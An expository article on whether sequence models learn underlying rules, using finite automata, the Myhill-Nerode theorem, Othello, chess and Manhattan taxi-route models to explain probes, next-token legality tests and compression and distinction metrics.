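# Finite automata and board games as tests of whether sequence models learn the underlying rules

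## What it means to learn a rule from sequences

A sequence model is trained to assign probabilities to the next token given the tokens so far. A token may be a word or part of a word, a chess move, or a turn at a street corner. Large language models are sequence models of text. Researchers also train much smaller models on strings from rule systems that can be written out in full, such as finite automata, chess, Othello, or a street map. They want to find out whether a model trained only on strings learns the rules that produced them, or only patterns that happen to fit its training data.

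Natural text cannot show whether a model has learned the underlying rules, because nobody can write those rules down and score answers against them. Suppose a language model completes "the glass fell off the table and" with "broke". A model with some account of glass and gravity would give this answer, and so would one that had met the phrase ten thousand times. To tell them apart, a tester would need to know every continuation that the world allows after any given text. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls the true distribution behind a natural language "unknown and complex". Without that distribution, according to *Transparency at the Source* (2023), researchers can neither measure how good a model's estimate is nor check whether the model has found the true patterns. Test questions may also be in the training corpus already, a problem that Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026)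 avoid in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* by inventing their languages. Skills also overlap. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* that a model may pick up an unfamiliar programming language from a few examples because its syntax resembles Python's, so its success is a poor guide to what those examples taught it.

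A known generator removes these difficulties. An experimenter who has the rules can sample as many new strings as the test needs and compute every token that may legally follow each one. Games work as well as invented grammars. A list of chess moves determines the board exactly, which is why *Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses chess for its benchmark of ten million games. The experimenter can then check the model's answer by calculation, without needing a judge to decide whether it sounds plausible.

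### The corridor

The standard machine for describing such rules is the deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. *Query Learning Bounds for Advice and Nominal Automata* (Zhou, 2024) gives the usual definition. The alphabet $\Sigma$ is a finite set of tokens, and $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all finite sequences over it, including the empty sequence $\varepsilon$. A DFA consists of a finite set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, a set $F \subseteq Q$ of accepting states, and a transition function $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ that gives the next state from the current state and the next token. It reads a sequence one token at a time and accepts it if it finishes in a state in $F$. A language is any set of sequences $K \subseteq \Sigma^*$, and it is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the sequences in it. The languages that matter here are sets of legal sequences.

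In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested several kinds of sequence model on walks along a short line. For example, a walker might start at position 1 in a corridor with positions 1 to 5. The tokens are L (one step left), S (stay) and R (one step right). Walls at the ends make L illegal at position 1 and R illegal at position 5.

| Current state | after L | after S | after R |
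|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | reject |
| reject | reject | reject | reject |

The table is the transition function. The alphabet is $\{L, S, R\}$, the initial state is 1, and the accepting states are the five positions. A sequence that breaks a rule enters a sixth state, "reject", and stays there whatever tokens follow.

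The sequence R S R L R takes the walker from 1 to 2, keeps it at 2, then takes it to 3, back to 2, and to 3 again. Two more Rs would lead to 5, and a third would hit the wall. The shorter sequence R R also ends at 3, so exactly the same continuations are legal after it. A state in this sense is everything about the past that still affects which continuations are legal. In the corridor, the state is the walker's position, which after any legal sequence is 1 plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls.

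Othello and city navigation can also be modelled as DFAs, each with a vastly larger $Q$. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats taxi directions in Manhattan as the language of a DFA whose states pair the current intersection with the destination. The 4,580 intersections give about 21 million states.

### What next-token training supplies

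Write $m(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a model $m$ assigns to token $a$ after the sequence $s$. Multiplying these probabilities along a string, with a special symbol to mark its end, gives the probability of the whole string. In the definition that Snæbjarnarson and colleagues use, a language model simply is such a distribution over strings. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss, which Ghosh and colleagues write, for a set $D$ of $n$ strings, as

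$$\text{loss}(D) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in D}\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i=1}^{|s|}\log m(s_i \mid s_1 \ldots s_{i-1}).$$

The loss is small when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. It does not include positions, walls or the transition table.

A model can lower its loss by keeping track of the position. Vafa and colleagues generated their walks, each 100 tokens long, by choosing uniformly among the legal moves at every step. On such data, the best possible model gives S and R one half each at position 1, L and S one half each at position 5, and every token one third in between. Its loss on a long walk averages about 0.97 (in natural-log units). A model that ignores the past and always gives each token one third has a loss of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, so tracking the position lowers the loss by at most roughly 0.12 per token. Training on random legal moves can still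 be enough for a model to learn which moves are legal. OthelloGPT, a network with 25 million parameters and the most-studied model in this literature, was trained only on sequences of random legal Othello moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that it learned to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves and reached over 99 per cent legal-move accuracy.

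In the ideal case, checking a model's next-token predictions would be enough. Vafa and colleagues proved that a model generates exactly the legal sequences of a DFA if and only if, after every legal sequence, it gives positive probability to the legal tokens and to no others. Trained networks don't meet this condition because they give every token some positive probability. Testers therefore count a token as allowed only if its probability is above a chosen acceptance threshold.

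A deeper obstacle is that a finite sample of walks is compatible with many rule systems, including one in which the right-hand wall disappears after the ten-thousandth token. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) distinguish sound models, which never continue a legal sequence illegally, from complete models, which can produce every legal sequence. They cite a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no method can use samples alone to learn models that are both sound and complete, even if the languages are all regular. Soundness alone is still possible in principle, under reasonable assumptions.

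The sample may also be lopsided. If every walker in the training data went straight to position 5 and stayed there, L would never occur, and the loss would not train the model to distinguish an L at position 4, which is legal, from an L at position 1, which is not. Balogh and Jelasity describe the same problem in chess, where training on good games does not let a model tell illegal moves from merely bad ones. What the model learns where the data leave the rule open depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to extrapolate from limited data in one way rather than another.

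### When two pasts count as the same

The corridor came with its states already labelled. A model receives no labels, so it matters that the legal strings alone determine the states. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved this in the 1950s. Call two sequences $x$ and $y$ equivalent under a language $K$ if every suffix is legal after both or after neither:

$$x \equiv_K y \iff \text{for all } z \in \Sigma^*: \; (xz \in K \iff yz \in K).$$

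This relation divides $\Sigma^*$ into classes. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, $K$ is regular exactly when the number of classes is finite, and that number equals the number of states in the smallest DFA that accepts $K$.

The proof has two parts. First, if a DFA accepts $K$, two sequences that lead to the same state have the same future and are therefore equivalent, so there cannot be more classes than states. Second, the classes themselves can serve as states. In the construction given in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (2026), the DFA starts in the class of $\varepsilon$, accepts in the classes whose members belong to $K$, and moves on token $a$ from the class of $p$ to the class of $pa$. The choice of $p$ within a class doesn't matter, because if $p$ and $p'$ are equivalent, so are $pa$ and $p'a$. Any suffix that separated $pa$ from $p'a$ would, with $a$ in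 front of it, separate $p$ from $p'$.

For the corridor the classes come out as follows.

| Class | Some of its members | Shortest illegal run of Ls |
|---|---|---|
| position 1 | $\varepsilon$, S, RL | L |
| position 2 | R, SR, RRL | LL |
| position 3 | RR, RSR, RSRLR | LLL |
| position 4 | RRR, RRSR | LLLL |
| position 5 | RRRR, RRRSR | LLLLL |
| reject | L, RLL, RRRRR | already illegal |

The last column shows that no two positions can merge. LL is illegal from position 2 but legal from 3, 4 and 5, and every other pair can be separated in the same way. A suffix that is legal from one state and illegal from another is called a distinguishing suffix, and Vafa and colleagues later based their tests of model outputs on such suffixes. There are six classes, so the six-state table given earlier is the smallest possible.

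Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same three next tokens, so telling them apart requires suffixes of at least two tokens.

Without the right-hand wall, the walker can go any distance to the right. The sequence of $n$ Rs then belongs to a different class for every $n$, because at most $n$ Ls can follow it without the walker hitting the left wall. There are therefore infinitely many classes, so the language is no longer regular and no DFA accepts it, even though the rule is shorter than before.

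### Four meanings of "it learned the rules"

A report that a model learned the rules of the corridor may be a claim about its outputs, about what its activations encode, about whether it uses that encoding, or about what it carries over to new tasks. Some of these claims can be true of a model while others are false. Researchers have used the phrase "world model" loosely for such claims, though *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes precise criteria.

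A claim about outputs can be easy to satisfy. A program that prints S forever never breaks a rule of the corridor, because staying put is legal everywhere, but it doesn't track the position or represent the walls. Generating all the legal sequences and no others requires much more, and a model can succeed at it partially. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured how much probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves over 1,000 games. The figure stayed low but rose as the games went on, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58, an increase that a single accuracy figure for whole games would hide.

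To test claims about encoding, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read the state from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a sequence. In OthelloGPT, simple linear probes recover the board with over 99 per cent accuracy from the end of the fourth layer onwards, as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* recounts.

A probe may be able to read a state from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that state to make its predictions. In the corridor, a linear probe can recover the position from any network that keeps running totals of the Ls and Rs, even if the network's predictions depend on something else. To test whether a network uses the state, researchers edit the activations to encode a different state and check whether the outputs change to match. Edits to OthelloGPT's encoded board do change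 its predictions. However, Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models and concluded that in most of them, the board a probe extracts has no causal role in choosing the next token.

In a corridor with five positions, Vafa and colleagues found that every model's top prediction was legal 100 per cent of the time. To test transfer, they then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the models further on a few labelled sequences, and looked at the labels the models predicted for the rest. A model that extrapolates by position gives the same label to any two sequences that end at the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, scored 0.48. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78. A model could achieve perfect legality in the corridor by always predicting S, which is always legal. Othello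 has no such safe move, yet the models' top predictions were still legal about 90 per cent of the time, while their extrapolations followed the board poorly.

A model can produce good outputs and have a readable state without having learned the automaton. The Manhattan model that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest routes almost always made legal top predictions, and a probe found the current intersection in 91 per cent of cases. Yet when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, the model accepted the same continuations after both in only about 10 per cent of cases. An Othello model trained on championship games failed in the same way. Cao and colleagues infer from that failure that a model can score almost perfectly on legal moves and board decoding while probably memorising statistics of its training sequences. They are right to say "probably", because treating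 one state as two shows that a model has not recovered the DFA but doesn't show what it learned instead.

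## Choosing the rule system and the training data

The experimenter has to choose a rule system and decide which of its legal sequences to train the model on. If the automaton has only a few states, the experimenter can check the model on every one, but the network may be able to memorize the answers. If the automaton has too many states to list, the network can't memorize the answers, but the experimenter can check only a sample of the states.

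Distinguishing suffixes can be long even when the rules are simple. Vafa and colleagues give the example of cumulative Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column, so the state is the number of discs in each column. They show two boards whose shortest distinguishing suffix has four moves, although about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both. If each column could hold 1,000 discs, a model that always gave every column a probability of 1/7 would predict a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states. A next-token test is therefore informative only in a game where different states usually allow different next tokens.

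A compression test also needs several sequences that lead to the same state. In Cumulative Connect-4, the order of moves doesn't matter, so 681,080,400 sequences lead to the board with two discs in every column. Random games of Othello seldom reach the same board once they have diverged. Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 of them and tested boards that at least two games had reached, which favours boards from early in the game.

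### The first neural test beds

*Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1989) used a grammar from the psychologist Arthur Reber's 1967 study of human learning. Each string starts with B, ends with E, and follows this table in between.

| Node | Legal next letters, with the node each leads to |
|---|---|
| 0 (after B) | T (1), P (2) |
| 1 | S (1), X (3) |
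| 2 | T (2), V (4) |
| 3 | X (2), S (5) |
| 4 | P (3), V (5) |
| 5 | E (end) |

Each of the five letters used between the opening B and the closing E appears twice in the table, with different successors. After an opening T the next letter must be S or X, but after any later T it must be T or V, so a network that remembers only the last letter will make mistakes. Nodes 1 and 3 allow the same two next letters, so telling them apart requires a longer continuation, such as SE, which is legal after BTX but illegal after BTS. Willamette University's *Reber Grammar* lists BTSSSE, in which SE follows node 1, among its illegal strings.

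The network had three hidden units and fed their activations back in as input at the next step. Cleeremans and colleagues trained it on 60,000 strings, generated by choosing between the two legal letters at each node with equal probability. They counted a letter as allowed if the activation of its output unit was above 0.3. Tested by this standard on 70,000 strings of random letters, the network accepted all the legal strings and rejected all the illegal ones. Memorization could explain part of that result. The string BTXSE comes up one time in eight, or about 7,500 times in the training data, and most of the legal strings that random letters produce are just as short. Strings more than 100 letters long provide better evidence, because the network predicted exactly the legal letters at every step even though the longest training string had 30 letters.

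The other early test bed was a set of seven regular languages over two tokens, which Masaru Tomita selected in 1982. Language 1 contains only strings of 1s, and its DFA has two states (*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, 2018). Language 4 forbids three 0s in a row, and language 6 requires the numbers of 1s and 0s to differ by a multiple of three. None of the seven needs more than five states. Giles, Miller and colleagues trained networks on languages of this kind in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992). *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) still calls Tomita's set a standard benchmark.

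These networks usually learned to accept or reject whole strings from labelled examples of both kinds, whereas a sequence model sees only legal examples. Even with illegal examples, a sample can be too small to determine the language. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, trained networks on Tomita's original examples and tested them on all 2,047 strings of up to ten tokens. For language 4, the training set contained only 17 of those strings, and the best of five networks classified 61 per cent of the 2,047 correctly. When the training set contained about a tenth of the strings, one of the five networks classified every string correctly and the worst scored 92 per cent.

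Later researchers added tasks that are harder to solve from recent tokens alone. In parity, the tokens are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In permutation tracking, each token rearranges a few objects, and the state is their current order. Five objects have 120 possible orders. Every token is legal at every step of these tasks, so any prediction would pass a test of legal moves, and experimenters ask the model for the state instead. According to *Chess-World-Model*, such tasks have been crucial for exposing what particular architectures cannot do, but they are often so small or regular that a larger model can find shortcuts or memorise much of the problem.

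### Games and maps

Othello has far too many possible games for a model to memorise. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced OthelloGPT, which uses one token for each of the 60 playable tiles. The tokens are arbitrary labels, so the model has to work out from the games alone that B4 and C4 are neighbours. It must also work out which discs change colour, because the transcript records only where players put new ones.

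Researchers can also change the rules of the game. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) includes one variant of Othello in which only the two outermost trapped discs change colour, another in which trapped discs disappear, and a third that keeps the rules but scrambles the tokens. The same sequence of moves can lead to different boards in different games, so an experimenter can test which rules a model is applying.

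*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) writes each chess move as a start square followed by an end square. The opening moves e2e4 e7e5 become the four tokens e2, e4, e7, e5, and the vocabulary has 77 tokens. An experimenter can stop halfway through a move and ask the model where the chosen piece may go. In one of the paper's examples, the sequence ends with f1, where White has a bishop, and the legal answers are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. If the model answers g1, it may not have tracked that the piece is a bishop. If it answers g2, it may not have tracked the pawn already there.

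The token format can also reveal part of the state. Toshniwal and colleagues added the type of the moving piece to some of the training moves. With 15,000 training games, this lowered the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely moves it is choosing between, from 23.6 to 15.9. With 200,000 games, perplexity fell only from 7.7 to 7.4, so with enough games the model could learn most of the information in the labels from the moves alone.

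*Chess-World-Model* instead uses one token per move, for a vocabulary of 20,482, and trains models to output the state after every move. The state includes more than the arrangement of pieces, because castling and en passant captures depend on earlier moves. The paper describes each state with 75 labels, 64 of them for the squares. The labels leave out the earlier positions needed to claim a draw by repetition.

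Vafa and colleagues wrote each Manhattan taxi route as an origin, a destination, a series of compass directions and an end symbol. The state includes the destination because the end symbol is legal only there. Where a turn is legal only for drivers arriving from one direction, the map splits the intersection into two nodes, so that the current node always determines the legal turns. Counting these copies, the map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

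Othello can be represented as a DFA because a game lasts at most 60 moves, so there are finitely many legal sequences and each could have its own state. Sequences that lead to the same board with the same player to move have the same legal continuations, so their states can merge. Each of the 64 tiles is black, white or empty, which gives at most $3^{64}$ boards, or about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$. A transition table of that length would be too long to write out, but a short program can compute the next board from any board and move.

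### Random play or expert play

If players choose uniformly among their legal moves, every legal move in a given position is equally likely to appear in the data. With ten legal moves, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 0.1 and illegal moves zero. An acceptance threshold of 0.01, which Vafa and colleagues used for their maps, easily separates legal moves from illegal ones.

Expert play makes this separation much harder. A grandmaster almost never gives away a queen for nothing, so the best possible predictor of grandmaster games would give such a move almost no probability. At a threshold of 0.01, the predictor would appear to treat the move as illegal, even if it had learned the rules perfectly. Shortest taxi routes have the same problem, because a driver may legally turn away from the destination but the training routes almost never include such a turn. Toshniwal and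 colleagues partly avoid this problem by scoring separately whether the model predicts the move that was played and whether its prediction is legal. In the bishop example, the player chose b5, but any of the five legal squares counts as correct on the second score. This score measures whether the moves the model ranks highest are legal, but not whether the model has learned that bad moves are legal too.

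The probabilities in the training data can affect learning even when the set of legal strings stays the same. Cleeremans and colleagues built a grammar in which the first letter determines the last, and the same middle sections can follow either first letter. When each middle section was equally probable after either first letter, the network never learned the connection between the first and last letters, even after 2.4 million letters. When the experimenters made some middle sections slightly more common after one first letter than after the other, the network predicted the last letter correctly in 66.9 per cent of trials and wrongly in 11.3 per cent, and was undecided in the rest. The test strings came from the unbiased grammar, so the network could not infer the last letter from the middle section. It had learned to retain the first letter because doing so had helped it predict the letters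 in between.

Random play also leaves gaps in the data. In a corridor with 1,000 positions, a random walk of 100 tokens from position 1 would rarely get past position 25, so the data would contain almost no evidence about the far wall.

Published comparisons of random and expert data also tend to differ in quantity. These are the training sets for the Othello and Manhattan models.

| Domain | How the moves were chosen | Training sequences |
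|---|---|---|
| Othello | by tournament players | about 112,000 |
| Othello | at random | 20 million |
| Manhattan | along shortest routes | 2.9 million |
| Manhattan | along shortest routes after random changes to street lengths | 31 million |
| Manhattan | at random | 91 million |

In Vafa and colleagues' results, the model trained on random walks through Manhattan recovers more of the map's structure than the one trained on shortest routes, but the kind of data may not be the only reason. The random walks contain 4.7 billion tokens, about 39 times as many as the shortest routes, and the reported random-walk model has 1.5 billion parameters instead of 89 million. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) compares equal amounts of data. With 20,000 games of each kind, GPT-2's top prediction was illegal 17.7 per cent of the time on tournament games and 26.8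 per cent on random ones. This shows that random data have no automatic advantage on the usual score, but not that expert data teach the rules better, because each model was tested on games of its own kind and expert games are more predictable.

Another option is to train on human games and test on random ones. *Chess-World-Model* tests on 10,000 random legal games and on a second set of random games cut to the lengths of human ones. Random games tend to be longer, so without the second set, a model might fail because of a game's length rather than its unfamiliar positions. The benchmark also includes a check that every move token in the random games occurs in the training data.

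### Keeping test sequences out of training

In a small system, the experimenter can count exactly what the model has seen. Cleeremans and colleagues limited Reber strings to at most eight letters between the opening B and the closing E, which leaves 43 legal strings, and trained a network on 21 of them. The network learned that either V or P may follow TSSXXV, but only V may follow TSSSXXV, because a string that continued with P would exceed the limit.

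Othello has too many possible games to count, so Li and colleagues left a quarter of the game tree out of the training data. Every game opens with C5, D6, E3 or F4, and their "skewed" training set of 20 million games included none that opened with C5. The resulting model's top prediction was legal 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for the model trained on all four openings. None of the test sequences were in its training data, so it cannot have been reproducing memorised games.

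The skewed set rules out memorisation of complete sequences, but not other explanations. Li and colleagues point out that different move orders can lead to the same board, so the training games may have passed through some of the test boards. A heuristic based on a few recent moves, or on which tiles are still empty, would also carry over to the test games, because it would work as well after C5 as after D6.

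The Manhattan hold-out has a similar limit. Vafa and colleagues made sure that no pair of origin and destination appeared in both training and test data. But a training route to the same destination may pass through the test route's origin, and the two routes can be identical from there. Withholding whole intersections would be stricter but unfair, because each of Manhattan's 9,846 streets is a separate fact, and no model could infer a street that appears in no training route. In Othello, one rule for flipping discs applies all over the board, so a model could work out what happens in positions it has never seen. On a map, a model has to memorise the streets, and the hold-out can only test whether it has also memorised the routes.

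### Baselines

An untrained network provides a baseline score. Li and colleagues reported that OthelloGPT with random weights made illegal top predictions 93.29 per cent of the time, so a model is unlikely to pick legal Othello moves by chance. Beating this baseline is easy, though, since almost any pattern learned from the data would be enough.

A more useful baseline is a simple frequency model that records only how often each token follows the previous one. On Reber strings generated like the training data, this model's top prediction is legal about 64 per cent of the time. Cleeremans and colleagues found that their network behaved similarly early in training, when it predicted every letter that could ever follow the current one.

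Accuracy on labelled strings also needs a baseline. Only 11 of the 2,047 short strings belong to Tomita's language 1, so a network that rejects every string is 99.5 per cent accurate. The same network would be 67 per cent accurate on language 6.

At the top of the scale is the true automaton. When players choose at random, the experimenter knows the exact probability of every next move, and Chawla and colleagues use this to place a model between pure guessing and perfect prediction:

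$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel U)}.$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution over next moves, $Q$ is the model's, and $U$ gives every move the same probability, whether or not it is legal. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the extra loss from predicting with the second distribution when the first is correct. A model that guesses uniformly scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Their model of ordinary Othello averaged 0.995. Unlike a plain count of legal predictions, this score is comparable between games with many legal moves and games with few.

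Researchers can also use the true automaton to check whether a test is fair. Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on the real Manhattan street map, which scored 1 on all of them, as it should. They also added random errors to routes from the real map, at the same rate as the model trained on random walks made errors. A map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one than a map reconstructed from the model's routes, so occasional random mistakes by a model with the right map would not explain this model's errors.

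## Testing the model's outputs against the rules

The usual way to test a model's outputs is to count how often its most probable next token is legal. Toshniwal and colleagues did this for chess, and Li and colleagues for Othello. Vafa and colleagues compared the model's top prediction with the street map after every token of each Manhattan test route.

Perfect next-token predictions would be enough for a model to generate exactly the legal suffixes. Suppose that after every legal sequence, the model gives positive probability to the legal tokens and no others. A longer suffix is legal exactly when each of its tokens is legal at the point where it occurs, because no sequence ever leaves the reject state. The model can generate the suffix exactly when it gives each token positive probability at that point. By assumption, these conditions are equivalent, so the model can generate a suffix exactly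 when it is legal. Conversely, a model that can generate exactly the legal suffixes must also predict next tokens perfectly, because each next token is a suffix of length one.

The proof requires the model to be right about every token after every legal sequence, but the usual test checks only one token after each sequence in a sample. In the corridor, a model that always predicts S scores 100 per cent, although it never allows L or R. A stricter test could compare all the tokens the model allows with all the legal ones, and this model would fail it. But even that test can give an almost perfect score to a model that has learned nothing about the state.

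### A model that ignores the board

In Cumulative Connect-4, the score of such a model is easy to calculate. Let each of the seven columns hold up to $n$ discs. A column can then contain anything from 0 to $n$ discs, so there are $(n+1)^7$ states. In $n^7$ of them no column is full, and all seven moves are legal. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened before, therefore allows exactly the legal moves in a share of states equal to

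$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^7.$$

This is about 34 per cent on a board of the ordinary height, $n = 6$, and 99.3 per cent when $n = 1000$. A more lenient test draws one move from the model in each state and checks whether it is legal. The model would score $n/(n+1)$ on that test, or 86 per cent on the ordinary board and 99.9 per cent on the tall one. The model's score rises with the height of the columns only because full columns become rarer.

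Per-token averages also hide how errors accumulate. A model that breaks a rule once in a thousand tokens gets only about 90 per cent of 100-token sequences entirely right. The taxi models' next-token scores all round to 100 per cent, but only 96 to 99 per cent of the routes they generated for new pairs of origin and destination were valid. For pairs drawn at random from the whole map, which differ from the pairs in training, 65 to 80 per cent were valid. An average can also miss rare failures. Balogh and Jelasity searched for sequences that provoke illegal moves, a method the next section covers, and showed that none of their training set-ups had produced a sound chess model.

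### The boundary between two states

Because different states can allow the same next tokens, Vafa and colleagues proposed comparing longer suffixes. Write $L(q)$ for the set of non-empty suffixes that are legal from state $q$. For two states $q_1$ and $q_2$, the Myhill-Nerode interior is $L(q_1) \cap L(q_2)$, the suffixes that are legal from both. These suffixes can't tell the states apart. The Myhill-Nerode boundary contains the suffixes that are legal from $q_1$ and become illegal from $q_2$ only at their last token:

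$$B(q_1, q_2) = \{a_1 \ldots a_k \in L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2) : a_1 \ldots a_j \in L(q_1) \cap L(q_2) \text{ for all } j < k\}.$$

For positions 2 and 3 in the corridor, the suffix RR is in the interior, because it leads from 2 to 4 and from 3 to 5. A third R is legal from 4 but hits the wall from 5, so RRR is in $B(2,3)$. LL leads from 3 to 1 but hits the left wall from 2, so it is in $B(3,2)$. Longer suffixes such as RRSR are also in $B(2,3)$. Since a walker can pause any number of times, the boundary is infinite, and a tester has to limit the length of the suffixes.

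A model has a boundary of its own, which lies between two sequences rather than two states. Let $s_1$ be a sequence that leads to $q_1$ and $s_2$ one that leads to $q_2$. Let $L_m(s)$ be the set of suffixes that the model allows after $s$, meaning that every token in the suffix has a probability above the acceptance threshold. Replacing $L(q_1)$ and $L(q_2)$ in the definition with $L_m(s_1)$ and $L_m(s_2)$ gives the model's boundary, $B_m(s_1, s_2)$. Two scores then compare the model with the rules:

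$$\text{boundary recall} = \frac{|B(q_1,q_2) \cap (L_m(s_1) \setminus L_m(s_2))|}{|B(q_1,q_2)|},$$

$$\text{boundary precision} = \frac{|B_m(s_1,s_2) \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))|}{|B_m(s_1,s_2)|}.$$

Recall is the share of the true distinguishing suffixes that the model allows after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Precision is the share of the model's distinguishing suffixes that actually distinguish the states.

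For example, RS ends at position 2 and RR ends at position 3. Suppose a model gives high probability to two more Rs after either sequence, then gives a third R a probability of 0.32 after RS and 0.004 after RR. With a threshold of 0.01, the model allows RRR only after RS, as the rules do. With a threshold of 0.001, it allows RRR after both and fails to distinguish RS from RR.

### Compression and distinction

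The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so recall is undefined and any suffix in the model's boundary is a mistake. A pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. The distinction test uses two sequences that lead to different states and is scored on both precision and recall.

A model that allows every token at every step allows the same suffixes after any two sequences, so it passes every compression test but has a distinction recall of 0. The model that always predicts S gets the same two scores. A model that tracks the walker's position perfectly but never allows S twice in a row has the opposite failure. It never makes an illegal move, and it correctly separates positions 2 and 3 with the suffixes RRR and LL. However, it fails the compression test because RS and SR both end at position 2, but the model allows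 S after SR and not after RS.

A poor model can get a high compression score in practice. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas followed a taxi model through training. After 200 steps its compression score was 0.40, although only 1.8 per cent of the rides it generated between distant points kept to the streets. The score fell to 0.00 by step 1,500 and rose to 0.48 by step 300,000. Early in training, the model could pass the test by allowing the same wrong continuations after both sequences.

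Vafa and colleagues estimated a network's boundary by sampling, because computing the whole boundary would mean checking exponentially many suffixes. Their compression test on the Manhattan map works as follows.

1. Choose a state at random, that is, a current intersection and a destination.
2. Choose a length at random and walk backwards that many streets from the current intersection, twice. This gives two different prefixes of equal length that lead to the same state.
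3. Sample 30 complete continuations from the model after the first prefix, using only tokens with a probability above 0.01.
4. Check every token of every continuation after the second prefix. If any of them has a probability of 0.01 or less, the pair scores 0. Otherwise it scores 1.
5. Average over the pairs of prefixes for each state, then over the states.

Drawing 30 samples can miss a disagreement but can't produce a false one, so the estimate is an upper bound. The score of the model trained on shortest routes fell from 0.14 with 10 samples to 0.12 with 20 and 0.10 with 30.

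For the distinction test, they chose two different states at random and a prefix leading to each. To measure recall, they used the true map to find the boundary suffixes of up to five tokens, and counted how many the model allowed after the first prefix but not after the second. To measure precision, they sampled 30 continuations from the model after the first prefix, cut each at the first token the model rejected after the second prefix, and checked these suffixes against the map. They averaged the scores over 1,000 pairs of states.

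The compression test is fair because it compares prefixes of equal length. No training route has more than 100 directions, so after 90 turns a perfect predictor would predict that the taxi heads for its destination, while after ten it would still allow for wandering. In the random-walk data, the best possible prediction depends only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of turns so far. All three are the same for both prefixes, so an ideal predictor of that data would pass at any threshold.

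### The taxi experiment

Vafa and colleagues built three training sets of routes through Manhattan. The first contains the shortest routes between the endpoints of New York taxi rides recorded between January and March 2014. For the second, they lengthened the streets at random in 50 different ways, as traffic might, before finding the shortest routes. The third contains random walks, which start at a random intersection and follow random streets for between 3 and 100 steps. The three sets contain about 120 million, 1.7 billion and 4.7 billion tokens, respectively.

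On each set they trained two transformers with the GPT-2 architecture, one with 89 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion. They kept the one that predicted held-out routes better, which was the smaller model for the shortest routes and the larger model for the other two sets. The models planned routes very well. For origins and destinations never paired in training, the model trained on shortest routes produced the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time.

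The models' scores on the map were as follows, with a threshold of 0.01.

| Model | Legal top predictions | Probe for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes, random street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
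| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The three trained models score the same on the next-token test, and the two trained on shortest routes score almost the same on the probe. On the new tests, for most pairs of states, those two models miss the suffixes that tell the states apart, and most of the distinctions they do make are false. The random-walk model separates different states almost perfectly but fails half of the compression tests. It passes all of them when the suffixes are a single token, so its disagreements appear only with longer suffixes. Besides scoring higher on these tests, it handles forced detours better, as the next section describes.

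Distinction is easier on this map than in the corridor, where three of the five positions allow the same next tokens. Beckmann and colleagues grouped Manhattan's intersections by their legal next turns and found 104 different sets of turns, with the most common set covering fewer than one in ten intersections. Two intersections chosen at random will therefore usually allow different next turns. A network that has learned which turns are legal at each intersection can tell many such pairs apart, even if it would confuse two intersections with identical turns.

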